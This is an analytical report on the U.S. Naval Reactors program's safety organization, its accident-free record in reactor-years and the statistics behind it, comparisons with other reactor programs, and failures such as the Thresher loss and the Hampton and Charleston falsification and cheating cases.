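The safety staff at Naval Reactors have no veto. Their section, Reactor Safety and Analysis, is one of about 25 at headquarters, and NASA described it as "one of many equals". When a proposed action involves safety, its author either asks the section to concur or sends it a copy. If the section objects, the objection goes up to the Director in the same way as one from the materials section.

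The section analyzes how each reactor design would behave in an accident, follows problems at commercial plants and coordinates safety policy, but the engineer responsible for the pump remains responsible for the safety of its new seal. The laboratories' safety committees have a similar role. They comment on proposals but do not approve them, and the general manager settles any disagreement.

NASA's team graded reviewers' independence from 0 to 5, based on who pays them and who receives their findings. It gave the head of the Naval Reactors safety section a 2, because that official reports to the top of the program. SUBSAFE's audit office got a 3 because it reports to someone above the program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of naval reactor designs got a 4, and Congress's General Accounting Office got a 5. The team warned that more independent reviewers often know less about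 what they are reviewing, so a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean a better review.

### Four ways to settle a technical dispute

NASA compared how four programs resolve technical disputes, including those about safety.

| Program | Who decides at first | What other specialists can do | Where a dispute goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | The program manager | Directors of engineering, safety, mission operations and flight crews give advice | The head of a NASA center, or senior spaceflight or safety officials at headquarters |
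| Naval Reactors | The head of the lead technical section | Other sections agree or record a dissent | The Director |
| New submarines, outside the reactor plant | The program manager together with a ship design manager from the engineering directorate | The design manager must agree | An assistant secretary of the Navy |
| Submarines in overhaul, outside the reactor plant | The program manager together with two technical representatives | Both representatives must agree | The commander of NAVSEA |

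NASA placed Naval Reactors closer to the shuttle program than to SUBSAFE because Naval Reactors and the shuttle program both had integrated authority, while SUBSAFE had separate authority. This placement is hard to reconcile with the view that the Navy owes its safety record to an independent safety office.

Naval Reactors and the shuttle program can treat the same doubt quite differently, despite their similar organization charts. At Naval Reactors, a technical section takes the lead, the project officer is one voice among several, and the letter stays at headquarters until the disagreement is resolved. The writer therefore has to act to get a doubtful change through. In the shuttle program, objectors could only advise and appeal, so they had to act to stop such a change.

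### How SUBSAFE divides the work

Sullivan (2003) explained to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. The engineering directorate controls the technical requirements, program managers carry out the work and manage cost and schedule, and a safety and quality assurance office audits everyone. Before a submarine's sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence that it is safe, with representatives of the other two groups present. Any of the three groups can stop the process until a problem is resolved.

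The evidence consists of records made during the work, such as weld forms and test results. Without them the Navy won't certify the submarine, even if the shipyard did the job well. For selected critical parts, auditors trace who installed the part, who inspected it, what training each had and where the metal came from. NASA noted that the audit office is fairly safe from budget pressure because a submarine can't operate without its certificate.

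Even here, the separation is incomplete. The executive in charge of buying submarines also gives each new one its final certification. For submarines in overhaul, the audit office and the program managers belong to the same directorate.

Separate authority can also weaken with time. Sullivan testified that reviews in the 1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency" after years of success, and that people had begun to treat SUBSAFE standards as goals. The Navy set up the independent audit office in 1985, 22 years after the program began, so SUBSAFE did not have all three groups in their present form for much of its history.

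NASA's team suggested SUBSAFE, not Naval Reactors, as the model for strengthening NASA's own safety audits. But it also cautioned that each additional veto reduces the program manager's authority, and with it the manager's accountability. This warning is close to Rickover's argument for having one responsible person.

### Who checks Naval Reactors from outside

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee review the safety analysis for each new naval reactor design. They bring knowledge of commercial plants and don't report to the Director, but they don't review the daily running of the fleet.

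The Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board examines crews at sea every year, usually spending two or three days aboard each ship. The board reports to the fleet as well as to Naval Reactors, so it is partly an outside check. But it applies standards that the Director sets, and it wouldn't be well placed to notice if one of them were wrong. State and federal environmental regulators can audit the program only in areas that the law doesn't assign to Naval Reactors.

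Other outside reviews have tended to begin with complaints. In 1980, two former instructors at a training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, made 17 allegations, including leaks of radioactive water and steam and exposure to asbestos dust. GAO (1980) investigated them. About a decade later, a larger GAO review examined allegations of overexposure to radiation, unsafe reactor design and careless disposal of waste. The chairman of a House subcommittee asked for that review partly because of the program's "historically limited external oversight", according to GAO.

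The auditors spent 14 months on the second review and had full access to staff and records. They read more than 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports from the program's land-based reactors since they began operating. NASA, which recounted the findings in 2003, said the events were typically insignificant, such as blown fuses, loose wires and training mistakes. At the laboratories, GAO also reviewed 919 formal audits by field offices over three years and 199 reports of radiological deficiencies from one month. It took these large numbers as a sign of thorough inspection, because nearly all the problems were minor.

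GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991) concluded that the program had adequate procedures to protect workers and the environment. That April, GAO had testified that there was no evidence that anyone had exceeded the annual radiation limit.

This is the strongest outside evidence that the office's internal reporting works. The auditors had no stake in the program, and they read about one in seven of the incident reports, enough that a pattern of serious events would have been difficult to hide. But they relied on records written by the program's own staff, and they studied laboratories and land-based reactors, not ships. Land-based reactors have no sailing schedule to meet, so the review provides little evidence of how the office handles schedule pressure.

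The most recent of these reviews describes how managers handled one employee's dissent. In May 2015, an employee told managers that the program's safety documents for its nuclear facilities were inadequate. Managers met with the employee several times, recorded an official concern and drew up an action plan. The employee resigned in July, and in August the Department of Energy's inspector general received a complaint from the same person. Program officials said the employee had agreed before leaving that the plan would be enough.

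The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016) found no sign that the program's safety policies or practices were inadequate. It rejected two of the three allegations and partly upheld the third, that the program had not updated its safety documents. The department's nuclear safety rule exempts Naval Reactors, but the program voluntarily compared itself with the rule in 2011 and found several major differences. By the time of the audit, it had dealt with two of them but had not fully considered others, including whether to combine its separate procedures for handling safety questions that employees raise. Officials did not regard this work as urgent and had put off the action plan until 2017 because of "higher Program priorities".

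None of this amounts to a dangerous lapse. Naval Reactors had found the gaps itself and believed its own practices were at least as safe as the rule required. But an employee had raised a concern and managers had agreed to act on it, and other jobs still came first. The Office of Inspector General could only suggest that the program finish the work. The audit covered laboratories and a land-based reactor site but, like GAO's reviews, not ships.

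Between such reviews, the public depends largely on what the office publishes about itself. Mueller and colleagues, who are on its staff, wrote its 2026 report on worker safety and health, and the Director approved it.

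## The safety record, counted and compared

Naval Reactors has worded its main safety claim in much the same way since the 1970s. In May 1979, two months after the Three Mile Island accident, Rickover told a House subcommittee that no naval reactor had ever had an accident and that no release of radioactivity had had "a significant effect on the environment" (Rickover, *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program now claims that there has never been a reactor accident, or a release with "an adverse effect on human health or the quality of the environment". The newer wording is a little stronger because it covers health and drops "significant".

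Other officials have worded their claims less carefully. Williams writes that no American vessel has had an accident with its reactor or a leak of radioactivity "that has harmed human health or the environment". Read literally, this allows for an accident that harmed nobody. Hruby, in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*, called the safety record "near flawless" but did not mention any flaws. Both were probably speaking loosely rather than admitting that something had gone wrong.

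Neither version of the official claim defines "reactor accident". If the program means serious damage to the fuel, as engineers usually do, many other failures would not count. USS Thresher sank in 1963 and USS Scorpion in 1968, with the loss of everyone aboard. Navy investigators thought Thresher's reactor had probably shut down during flooding, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. Its loss was not a reactor accident in the engineers' sense.

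The fuel in both wrecks seems to be intact. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that survey teams last sampled the two sites in 1998. In the sediment, the teams found traces of radioactive cobalt from the cooling water, but nothing from the fuel.

The Department of Energy appoints an investigation board when an event exposes someone to 10 rem or more of external radiation. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that no event in the program's history has reached the 10-rem threshold.

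### How much operation the claim covers

Engineers compare nuclear safety records in reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so a modern aircraft carrier, which has two reactors, adds two per year.

Rickover reported more than 1,800 reactor-years in 1979, and NASA reported more than 5,400 in 2003. The total had passed 7,100 in the program's handbook (Department of Energy, 2021) and 7,600 by December 2024. The highest figure so far, more than 7,700, appears in background information about the Navy in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*.

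These totals are consistent with the size of the fleet. Rickover was responsible for 153 reactors in 1979, and the total grew by about 150 reactor-years annually over the next 24 years. The fleet then shrank to fewer than 100 reactors, and the total has grown by about 100 reactor-years annually since 2003.

Some other official totals are harder to reconcile. NASA wrote in 2003 that the program had put 500 reactor cores into operation, but the program's own figure for December 2024 is 457. A running total can't fall, so the two figures must use different counting rules. The reactor-year totals are precise enough only for rough statistics.

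### Doses, releases and injuries

Radiation doses vary from year to year, so they contain more information than a count that is always zero. In 2025 the fleet's personnel received a total of 104 rem and shipyard workers received 236, averages of 0.006 and 0.009 rem per monitored person. Both totals were higher than in 2024, partly because more ships were in overhaul. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) reports a total of 25.4 rem at the program's laboratories and land-based reactors, an average of 0.005. The federal limit is 5 rem a year for each worker, and nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

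Radiation exposure in the program has fallen sharply over the long term. The average shipyard worker received a quarter of a rem in 1978, about 28 times the 2025 figure. The combined total for ships and shipyards is now about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, even though more nuclear ships are in service. The program also adopted the 5-rem annual limit in 1967, 27 years before it became the federal limit.

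At least part of this reflects Rickover's refusal to cut radiation shielding. He told the subcommittee that people had often pressed him to do so to make new ships smaller and lighter. Removing 100 tons of shielding would have cut a typical submarine's weight by only 2 percent and increased the crew's radiation exposure tenfold. The legal texts cannot document this kind of decision, although this one concerned everyday radiation rather than the risk of a meltdown.

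Releases into harbors are also very small. Since 1971, all the Navy's nuclear ships and their support facilities together have released less than 0.002 curie a year of long-lived gamma radioactivity, mostly cobalt-60, within 12 miles of shore. The program compares this to the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. The figure excludes tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. The Navy releases up to 200 curies of tritium a year, which is less than a single commercial nuclear station releases, and nearly all of it is released more than 12 miles from shore.

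The best outside check on contamination came when the Navy closed its Charleston and Mare Island shipyards in 1996. Workers analyzed more than 40,000 samples at each yard and removed about as much radioactivity as a household smoke detector contains. The Environmental Protection Agency and the two states confirmed the results with their own surveys. The program's laboratories and prototype sites will cost more to clean up. Houston told senators in April 2026 that the program had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for inactive facilities. These liabilities are part of the environmental record, though they don't contradict the claim that releases have harmed nobody.

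Naval Reactors' injury rate is well below that of general industry but about the same as that of the Department of Energy as a whole. In 2025 the program's laboratories and training sites had 0.73 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The rate across general industry was 2.6 in 2024. The department's rate was 0.72, and most of its sites have nothing to do with Naval Reactors. The program had a higher rate of injuries that kept people off work, 0.29 compared with the department's 0.16. Laboratory work and federal safety rules probably explain most of the gap with general industry.

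Mueller and colleagues, who compiled the injury figures, also count near misses, such as a worker on a roof without a harness. They counted 51 in 2025, compared with 36 to 39 in each of the previous four years. The program has had no work-related deaths at these sites since 1986. None of these figures covers ships or shipyards, where the work is more dangerous.

### Who keeps the figures

The program collects nearly all of this data itself, and its own staff wrote all four of the May 2026 reports.

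Outsiders have checked parts of the data. A Department of Energy laboratory tests samples from each harbor at least once a year. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed the harbors independently, with similar results. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, examined the dose records at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard and judged the probability of unreported accidents "extremely small". That is reassuring, but the review covered one shipyard and is more than 40 years old.

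Compensation claims show how much the safety record depends on who does the counting. The program's table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury over its history, of which 73 succeeded. According to a footnote, the table has left out new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs since 2023 because the Navy thinks the department grants them without scientific grounds. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128, which is more than the 73 successes in the entire table.

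The Navy may well be right about the science. In 89 percent of the successful 2025 claims, the veteran's lifetime dose was under 1 rem, and the department can consider causes other than radiation. But the program decided that another agency's decisions were wrong and left them out of its main count. It disclosed this and gave the numbers, which many organizations would not do.

The program is also inconsistent about health studies. Its handbook lists four large studies of submariners and shipyard workers and states that none showed a cancer risk linked to radiation. The longer exposure report mentions another study, of a limited population, that found slightly more leukemia at higher doses.

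Secrecy affects some data more than others. The waste table omits spent fuel and classified components, and outsiders cannot see the detailed operating history of any ship's reactor. Incident counts would be more useful than accident counts because incidents are far more common, but the program has repeatedly widened its definition of a radiological incident to include smaller problems. Mueller and colleagues concede that nobody can measure performance over time by counting incidents.

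The Navy would have trouble hiding a large reactor accident. More than a hundred sailors serve on a submarine, host countries test their own harbors, and a ship with a ruined core would disappear from service. Minor fuel damage would be much easier to hide. The statistics below assume that the official count of zero is correct for serious accidents.

### What zero accidents can rule out

A run of zeros is informative only if it is long enough that one would have expected something to happen. If someone rolls a die 18 times without getting a six, one might begin to suspect the die, because an ordinary die would do that only about 4 percent of the time. Three rolls without a six would be no reason for suspicion.

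The same reasoning works for reactors. If accidents happen at a rate of *r* per reactor-year, the chance of having none in *N* reactor-years is about e^(−rN). That chance is about 5 percent when *r* is 3/*N*, and lower when *r* is higher. So after *N* reactor-years without an accident, statisticians put the 95 percent upper limit on the rate at about 3/*N*.

| Date | Reactor-years | Upper limit on the accident rate | Chance of no accidents if the true rate were 1 in 4,000 |
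|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,800 | 1 in 600 | 64% |
| 2003 | 5,400 | 1 in 1,800 | 26% |
| December 2024 | 7,600 | 1 in 2,500 | 15% |
| Latest figure | 7,700 | 1 in 2,600 | 15% |

The limit is only an upper bound on the accident rate. Zero accidents in 7,700 reactor-years is consistent with a rate of one per million reactor-years, but also with one per 11,000, which would give a 50 percent chance of no accidents in that much operation. With about 100 reactors operating, that rate would mean an accident about every 110 years on average.

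The formula also assumes that each reactor-year is a separate trial with the same risk, which is generous. By 2003 the Navy had used only 27 plant designs in 210 ships. If one design had a hidden flaw, every ship using it would share that flaw, and years of trouble-free operation might only mean that nothing had triggered it yet. The risk was probably also higher in the 1950s than it is now, which a single average doesn't show.

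### The civilian fleet

The last column of the table uses a rate of 1 in 4,000 because that is roughly the civilian rate if one counts only severe core melts in power reactors. The world's nuclear power plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, according to International Atomic Energy Agency records. In that time, five power reactors have suffered severe core melts, or 1 per 4,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

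The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima reactors to fail, so counting them as one accident is more natural for estimating accident frequency. That leaves three accidents, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. The count could also include smaller melts, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, Bohunice in Czechoslovakia in 1977 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Or it could cover only pressurized-water reactors, the type the Navy uses, which account for roughly 10,000 of the civilian reactor-years and one of the melts, at Three Mile Island.

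| Civilian accidents counted | Approximate rate | Chance of none in 5,400 reactor-years | Chance of none in 7,700 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water reactors only | 1 in 10,000 | 58% | 46% |
| All types, Fukushima once | 1 in 6,700 | 44% | 32% |
| All types, Fukushima three times | 1 in 4,000 | 26% | 15% |
| The same, plus five smaller melts | 1 in 2,000 | 7% | 2% |

The comparison depends more on what is counted than on the 2,300 reactor-years the Navy has added since 2003. The last row makes the Navy look much better than the first does. The first row seems the fairest test of the organization because it compares similar reactors. On that test, a navy no safer than the civilian industry would have had nearly an even chance of the same record. The last row would be fair only if the Navy's claim also covered partial melting of a few fuel elements. In addition, most of the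 smaller melts happened in early or unusual designs.

These calculations also treat the civilian rate as known, although it depends on a handful of events. A test that avoids this assumption is to pool the Navy's 7,700 reactor-years with the civilian 20,000 and distribute the accidents among them at random. If there were five accidents, all five would fall on the civilian side about 20 percent of the time. With three accidents, the figure is 38 percent. Both probabilities are too high for the result to be strong statistical evidence that the Navy is safer.

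American nuclear power plants have also avoided a core melt since Three Mile Island, over about 4,500 reactor-years of operation. Private companies own most of them and a separate federal commission regulates them, an arrangement very different from Naval Reactors. The comparison is imperfect because the industry hired many former Navy nuclear officers after 1979, but it still shows that a long run without a meltdown doesn't require the Navy's kind of organization.

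A reactor-year at sea also differs from one on land in ways that make the Navy's task easier. A submarine reactor produces a small fraction of the heat of a large power station, so there is less decay heat to remove after a shutdown. It spends much of its life at low power or shut down in port. It also has an ocean to carry the heat away, provided the cooling systems work.

Rickover argued that other conditions make naval reactors harder to keep safe. Naval plants have to withstand battle shock far greater than the earthquake loads that civilian plants allow for, and they change power much faster. A ship also has no electricity grid to fall back on. He responded in part by designing for the worst credible circumstances instead of relying on probabilities, and by testing each new type of plant on land first.

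### The Soviet, British and French navies

The Soviet navy offers the only foreign comparison of similar size. It and its Russian successor have run submarine reactors for perhaps 6,000 reactor-years or more, although the total is uncertain. At least five serious reactor accidents are now public knowledge:

- **K-19, 1961:** The reactor lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no backup cooling system, and eight men died within weeks after improvising one.
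- **K-11, 1965:** The chain reaction restarted during refueling, when workers lifted the reactor lid and the control rods rose with it.
- **K-27, 1968:** Blocked coolant damaged the fuel in a reactor cooled by liquid metal, and nine men died.
- **K-431, 1985:** The chain reaction restarted during refueling near Vladivostok. The explosion killed ten men.
- **K-192, 1989:** The reactor lost coolant off Norway, and the core was damaged.

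Five accidents in 6,000 reactor-years is one per 1,200 reactor-years. At that rate, the US Navy would have expected about six accidents by now, and its chance of having none would be about 0.2 percent. Even if the Soviet count of reactor-years is off by a third, luck does not plausibly explain the difference between the two navies' records.

However, the two programs differed in many ways besides organization. Soviet leaders were trying to catch up with the Americans, and the yard finished K-19 in a rush. Most Soviet nuclear submarines had two reactors, and some used liquid metal as coolant. Soviet industry had more trouble making sound welds and pipes. Because of secrecy, even people inside the program often didn't hear about earlier accidents.

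The two refueling accidents are the best evidence that organization mattered. They happened 20 years apart in much the same way, and preventing the second required no new technology, mainly a rule for lifting a reactor lid and someone to enforce it. The K-27 accident is more ambiguous because it may reflect both the hazards of liquid-metal cooling and the organizational judgment behind using it. Naval Reactors had tried a liquid-metal plant in USS Seawolf and removed it eight years before the K-27 accident.

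Britain and France have much smaller nuclear fleets, and neither has reported a core melt at sea. Britain has probably accumulated a little under 1,000 reactor-years since the 1960s, and France about 500. Even at the civilian rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years, the two together would have had nearly a 70 percent chance of no such accident, so their records are too short to show whether their programs are excellent or ordinary.

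The British record isn't independent of the American one either. The United States agreed in 1958 to share naval reactor technology with Britain, whose first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, used an American reactor. Later British plants were based partly on American designs. Both European programs also have safety regulators outside the office that builds the reactors, so their lack of accidents doesn't support putting everything under one head.

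Both countries have also had incidents that the words "no reactor accident" can leave out. In 1994 a steam leak in the engine spaces of the French submarine Émeraude killed ten men, but it came from the part of the plant that uses the steam, not from the reactor. In January 2012 a British test reactor in Scotland showed signs of a tiny breach in its fuel cladding. The government told Parliament about it in March 2014.

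### The Army reactor that killed three men

The US Army's reactor program is a closer comparison in some ways, because it ran in the same country and during the same years as Rickover's. The Army wanted small reactors to supply heat and electricity to remote bases. SL-1, a prototype for Arctic radar stations, stood at the same federal test site in Idaho as the Navy's prototypes. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both programs.

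On the night of January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reassembling SL-1's control rod drives after a maintenance shutdown. The job required lifting the central rod about 4 inches by hand, but one of the men raised it about 20. The reactor's power surged within a fraction of a second, water flashed to steam, and the explosion killed all three. Nobody has established why he lifted the rod so far.

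The Army program ran eight reactors for perhaps 60 reactor-years in total. At a rate of one accident per 4,000 reactor-years, a program that small would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of an accident. Its one accident is therefore stronger evidence of high risk than decades without an accident in a large program are of low risk. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because people remember the Army program largely for its accident, and with enough small reactor programs in the world, one of them was likely to have an accident by chance.

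SL-1's design was obviously dangerous, because pulling out one rod could start the chain reaction and the crew had to handle that rod. The Army wanted a reactor that was cheap, light enough to fly to the Arctic and simple enough for a few soldiers to run. Control rods had repeatedly stuck in the months before the accident.

Design and budget don't fully explain the SL-1 accident, because people had to approve the design and decide that a reactor with sticking rods could keep running. Responsibility was divided among several organizations. One laboratory had designed the reactor, a company operated it under contract, military crews worked the shifts and the commission's Idaho office supervised. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that when several people share responsibility, "no one is responsible". SL-1 fits his argument well, although a single bad decision-maker could have approved the same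 rod.

The Navy provides a smaller comparison. From 1962 to 1972 it operated one of the Army program's reactors at McMurdo Station in Antarctica, through a construction branch rather than Rickover's office. The reactor was unreliable, and the Navy shut it down after finding signs of a coolant leak, then shipped thousands of tons of contaminated soil and rock to the United States. There was no meltdown, and the plant was unusual and in a terrible location. Still, the case suggests that Navy crews and discipline were not enough by themselves to run a reactor well.

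### Organization and conditions

The comparison with the Soviet navy shows that American naval reactors have almost certainly been safer. They may well have been safer than civilian power reactors of the same type too, given the shielding, the margins and the falling radiation doses, but the accident count alone does not prove it.

The safety record also doesn't show how much credit belongs to the organization and how much to its circumstances. Small reactors, generous funding and an ocean for cooling were circumstances of the job, but Rickover's office chose and defended ordinary water as coolant, thick shielding and prototypes on land. Treating those choices as favorable conditions and adjusting for them would discount some of the office's best work. Anyone who credits them all to the organization, though, has to explain why civilian companies with very different organizations also settled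 on water-cooled reactors and also went decades without a meltdown.

Waiting for more data won't help much. If naval reactors had accidents at the civilian rate of 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, the Navy would still have a 5 percent chance of running for 12,000 reactor-years without one. At the present pace, it will reach that total around 2070.

Data on smaller events could answer the question sooner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes figures for each American power plant on unplanned shutdowns and safety system failures, which happen often enough to compare from year to year. If Naval Reactors released similar, consistently defined figures for its ships, outsiders could compare the two fleets within a few years. But figures on unplanned shutdowns would also reveal something about the ships that an enemy might want to know, so the program has a reason to keep them secret other than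 protecting its reputation.

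## Failures, misconduct and costs under the same system

Naval Reactors' record of zero reactor accidents excludes failures in which no fuel melted. The worst of these was the loss of USS Thresher on April 10, 1963, which killed all 129 people aboard.

### The loss of Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet submarines. Published estimates put its test depth, the deepest it could go in normal operation, at 1,300 feet, almost twice that of earlier boats. It had just spent nine months in Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. It was off Cape Cod, in water 8,400 feet deep, making its first dive to test depth since leaving the yard.

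The most likely weak point was the piping that carried seawater through the submarine. Sullivan testified that about 3,000 silver-brazed joints, which are held together by a thin layer of melted alloy, were exposed to full sea pressure. The shipyard inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, as many as it could without delaying the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, Thresher would have had more than 400 substandard joints.

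The U.S. Navy's court of inquiry into the loss of the submarine Thresher thought water probably came in through a hole 2 to 5 inches wide in the engine room, and that an electrical fault then shut down the reactor automatically. The crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, but the air system was weak and prone to freezing. At 9:13 a.m. the crew told the escort ship by underwater telephone that Thresher was "experiencing minor difficulties". The hull collapsed about five minutes later.

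At that depth, the engines were the crew's best chance of survival. The court calculated that if the main turbines had kept running much longer, Thresher could have surfaced despite a break in almost any pipe aboard.

Naval Reactors had a part in two decisions that made the loss of power more likely and harder to survive. One concerned the speed of the reactor's coolant pumps. James Bryant, a retired submarine captain whose lawsuit forced the Navy to release the inquiry's records, examined that decision with colleagues for the U.S. Naval Institute. At fast speed the pumps needed so much electricity that only the steam-driven generators could supply it. If those generators faltered, the pumps stopped and the reactor shut down. At slow speed the pumps could run on the battery. In April 1961, hours before Thresher's first sea trials, Rickover agreed at a meeting to run the pumps at fast speed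 during deep dives so that full power would be available at once. The crew was still following that policy two years later.

The other decision was to require crews to stop the flow of steam to the engines after an automatic shutdown. This protected the reactor, because drawing steam cools the water in the core, and colder water strengthens the chain reaction and puts stress on hot metal. But the heat left in the plant could have driven the engines for a few minutes, which Rickover testified was enough to reach the surface. He had already authorized a procedure for using that heat aboard the missile submarine George Washington, but not aboard other nuclear submarines, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. Naval Reactors approved the procedure for general use only after Thresher sank, and also shortened the time needed to restart a reactor.

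Rickover had better judgment about much of the rest. He testified that the 1961 dive plan was unsafe and that he had it changed to allow more time. Duncan recounts that in February 1962 Rickover warned the head of the Bureau of Ships, which was responsible for the hull and its piping, that seawater systems were "equally as important" as nuclear ones. Rickover was not responsible for approving the bad joints or the weak air system. The naval historian Norman Polmar thought Bryant's criticism of Rickover was harsh, according to The Day's *Did flawed operational rules doom the Thresher?* (2020).

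How much blame Naval Reactors deserves depends partly on what failed first. According to a letter on the website NavSource, based on recordings from the Navy's underwater listening network, an electrical failure at 9:11 stopped the pumps and shut down the reactor before any major flooding. If so, the rules about pumps and steam matter more than the joints. The U.S. Navy maintains that nobody has conclusively determined the cause and that no new evidence has appeared.

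Thresher's loss was not a reactor accident in either version, because the automatic shutdown apparently protected the fuel. Mueller and colleagues explain that seawater adds cooling and that the metal around the fuel corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year. USNI News' *Newly Declassified Report Shows How Rickover Worked to Explain Radiation Risk* (2022) reports that Rickover worked at the time to reassure Congress and the public that the wreck would not explode or contaminate the sea. Not counting Thresher as a reactor accident is fair as a claim about radioactivity, but it is too generous as a measure of the office's work, because a rule that protects a reactor can still lead to the loss of the ship.

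The court blamed no individual and found that no organization in the Navy had sole responsibility for submarine safety. The Navy's main response was SUBSAFE, which did not change Rickover's authority over reactors.

### False records aboard USS Hampton

Sailors on the attack submarine USS Hampton skipped required tests of the reactor's cooling water and recorded results anyway. The tests matter because the wrong water chemistry slowly corrodes the plant. According to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*, other members of Hampton's squadron discovered the problem during a routine examination in 2007, and the Navy preliminarily found that tests had been skipped for more than a month.

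The falsification had lasted much longer. Fox News reported that the Navy's final report traced it back to November 2006 and also found cheating on officers' advancement exams. The Navy disciplined 11 officers and sailors and dismissed the captain and the chief engineer.

The Navy said in its defense that nobody had ever been in danger, and inspectors found no damage to the core. A routine check caught the problem, and those punished included the ship's commanding officer. But corrosion takes years, so an undamaged core after several months is weak evidence that the missing tests were harmless. The office's system for catching small faults early relies on honest logs. A sailor who invents a normal reading undermines that system more than one who forgets to take it, because a reviewer can notice a blank entry and ask about it.

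### Exam cheating at Charleston

In a longer-running case, a senior enlisted sailor at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, reported on February 2, 2014, that instructors were cheating on a written exam that qualified them to supervise the engineering watch on a training reactor. Two days later, the Chief of Naval Operations and John Richardson, then Director of Naval Reactors, announced the case at a briefing (Department of Defense, 2014).

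Before 2007, someone took a master file of exam questions and answers from a Navy computer, and sailors passed it around by personal email, disks and thumb drives. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reported that the file held all 600 answers to five versions of the exam. Each sailor also got a separate tip about which version to expect. The cheating worked for at least seven years because the site used the five versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004, although its rules required frequent changes.

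Investigators implicated 78 sailors. The Navy expelled 34, gave two others suspended punishments and put 10 suspected ringleaders under criminal investigation. Richardson cleared the remaining 32. One officer received a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams, and the investigation found that commanders were not directly at fault.

Management's penalty was light for a program whose founder insisted on finding the one person responsible. The sailors cheated, but their superiors left the same questions in use for a decade. If senior headquarters staff were still evaluating training sites every two years, as they were in 2003, they did about three evaluations while the cheating ring was operating.

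Richardson argued that there was "never any question" about the reactors' safety and that the cheating had not spread beyond one unit. The second claim rested on an investigation that included interviews with more than 800 people, according to *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014). The instructors also had fleet experience, so they were not beginners cheating to earn a first qualification. Still, the exam was supposed to test what they knew, and for seven years the Navy could not rely on the results.

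How the ring ended is more worrying than how it began. Naval Reactors encourages its engineers to write formal dissents, but at least 32 people aboard the training ship knew about the ring, and seven of them told investigators they had stayed silent for fear of repercussions. The sailor who finally came forward did so after reading about an exam scandal among Air Force missile officers in Montana, which made him more afraid of being caught.

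### Cases after 2014

The most serious publicly known case since then began at headquarters. Jonathan Toebbe, a Naval Reactors nuclear engineer, spent several years taking restricted documents about submarine reactors past security a few pages at a time. In 2020 he offered them to a foreign government, which passed his letter to the FBI. In 2022 a federal court sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison and his wife, who had acted as a lookout, to more than 21. Although the case did not involve a lapse in reactor safety, Toebbe had passed the office's demanding hiring process, and the foreign government, rather than the office, exposed him.

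Misconduct has also gone undetected under separate technical authority. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, until a colleague noticed an altered record. Hull castings fall under SUBSAFE, whose auditors rely on written evidence, and some of the evidence the foundry supplied was false.

### Heavy reactors and expensive ships

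Some drawbacks of Rickover's authority came from decisions made openly. Critics complained for decades that he kept the Navy on heavy pressurized-water reactors and blocked lighter alternatives.

The Soviet navy's Alfa-class submarines showed what a lighter reactor could do. They entered service in the 1970s, could exceed 40 knots, and displaced less than half as much as the American Los Angeles class. Their reactors were very compact because they used a mixture of lead and bismuth as coolant. But the mixture solidifies at about 125°C, so crews or shore facilities had to keep it hot even in port, and in the first boat it froze and ruined the reactor. The Soviet navy built only seven Alfas and retired most of them by 1990. Rickover's defenders saw avoiding this kind of trouble as the main purpose of his conservatism.

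Rickover seems to have accepted new ideas when they simplified the plant and resisted them when they reduced its margins. For example, USS Narwhal, which joined the fleet in 1969, had a reactor whose water could circulate without pumps at low power. This reduced noise and removed one way cooling could fail. Nobody can say whether a lighter American design would have worked, because Rickover had enough control over the money and the laboratories to prevent a full trial.

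The Los Angeles class is a harder case for Rickover's defenders, because the dispute was about speed. In the late 1960s he pushed for a fast submarine with a reactor derived from one for surface ships, and it was chosen over other concepts that Navy designers were studying. The new plant was about twice as powerful as its predecessor, and the submarine grew by roughly 2,000 tons. To save weight, designers made the hull somewhat weaker, and published estimates of test depth fell from 1,300 feet to about 950. The extra speed may have been worth the lost depth, but this was a judgment about naval warfare, and Rickover's responsibility for reactor safety didn't make him the best person to decide it.

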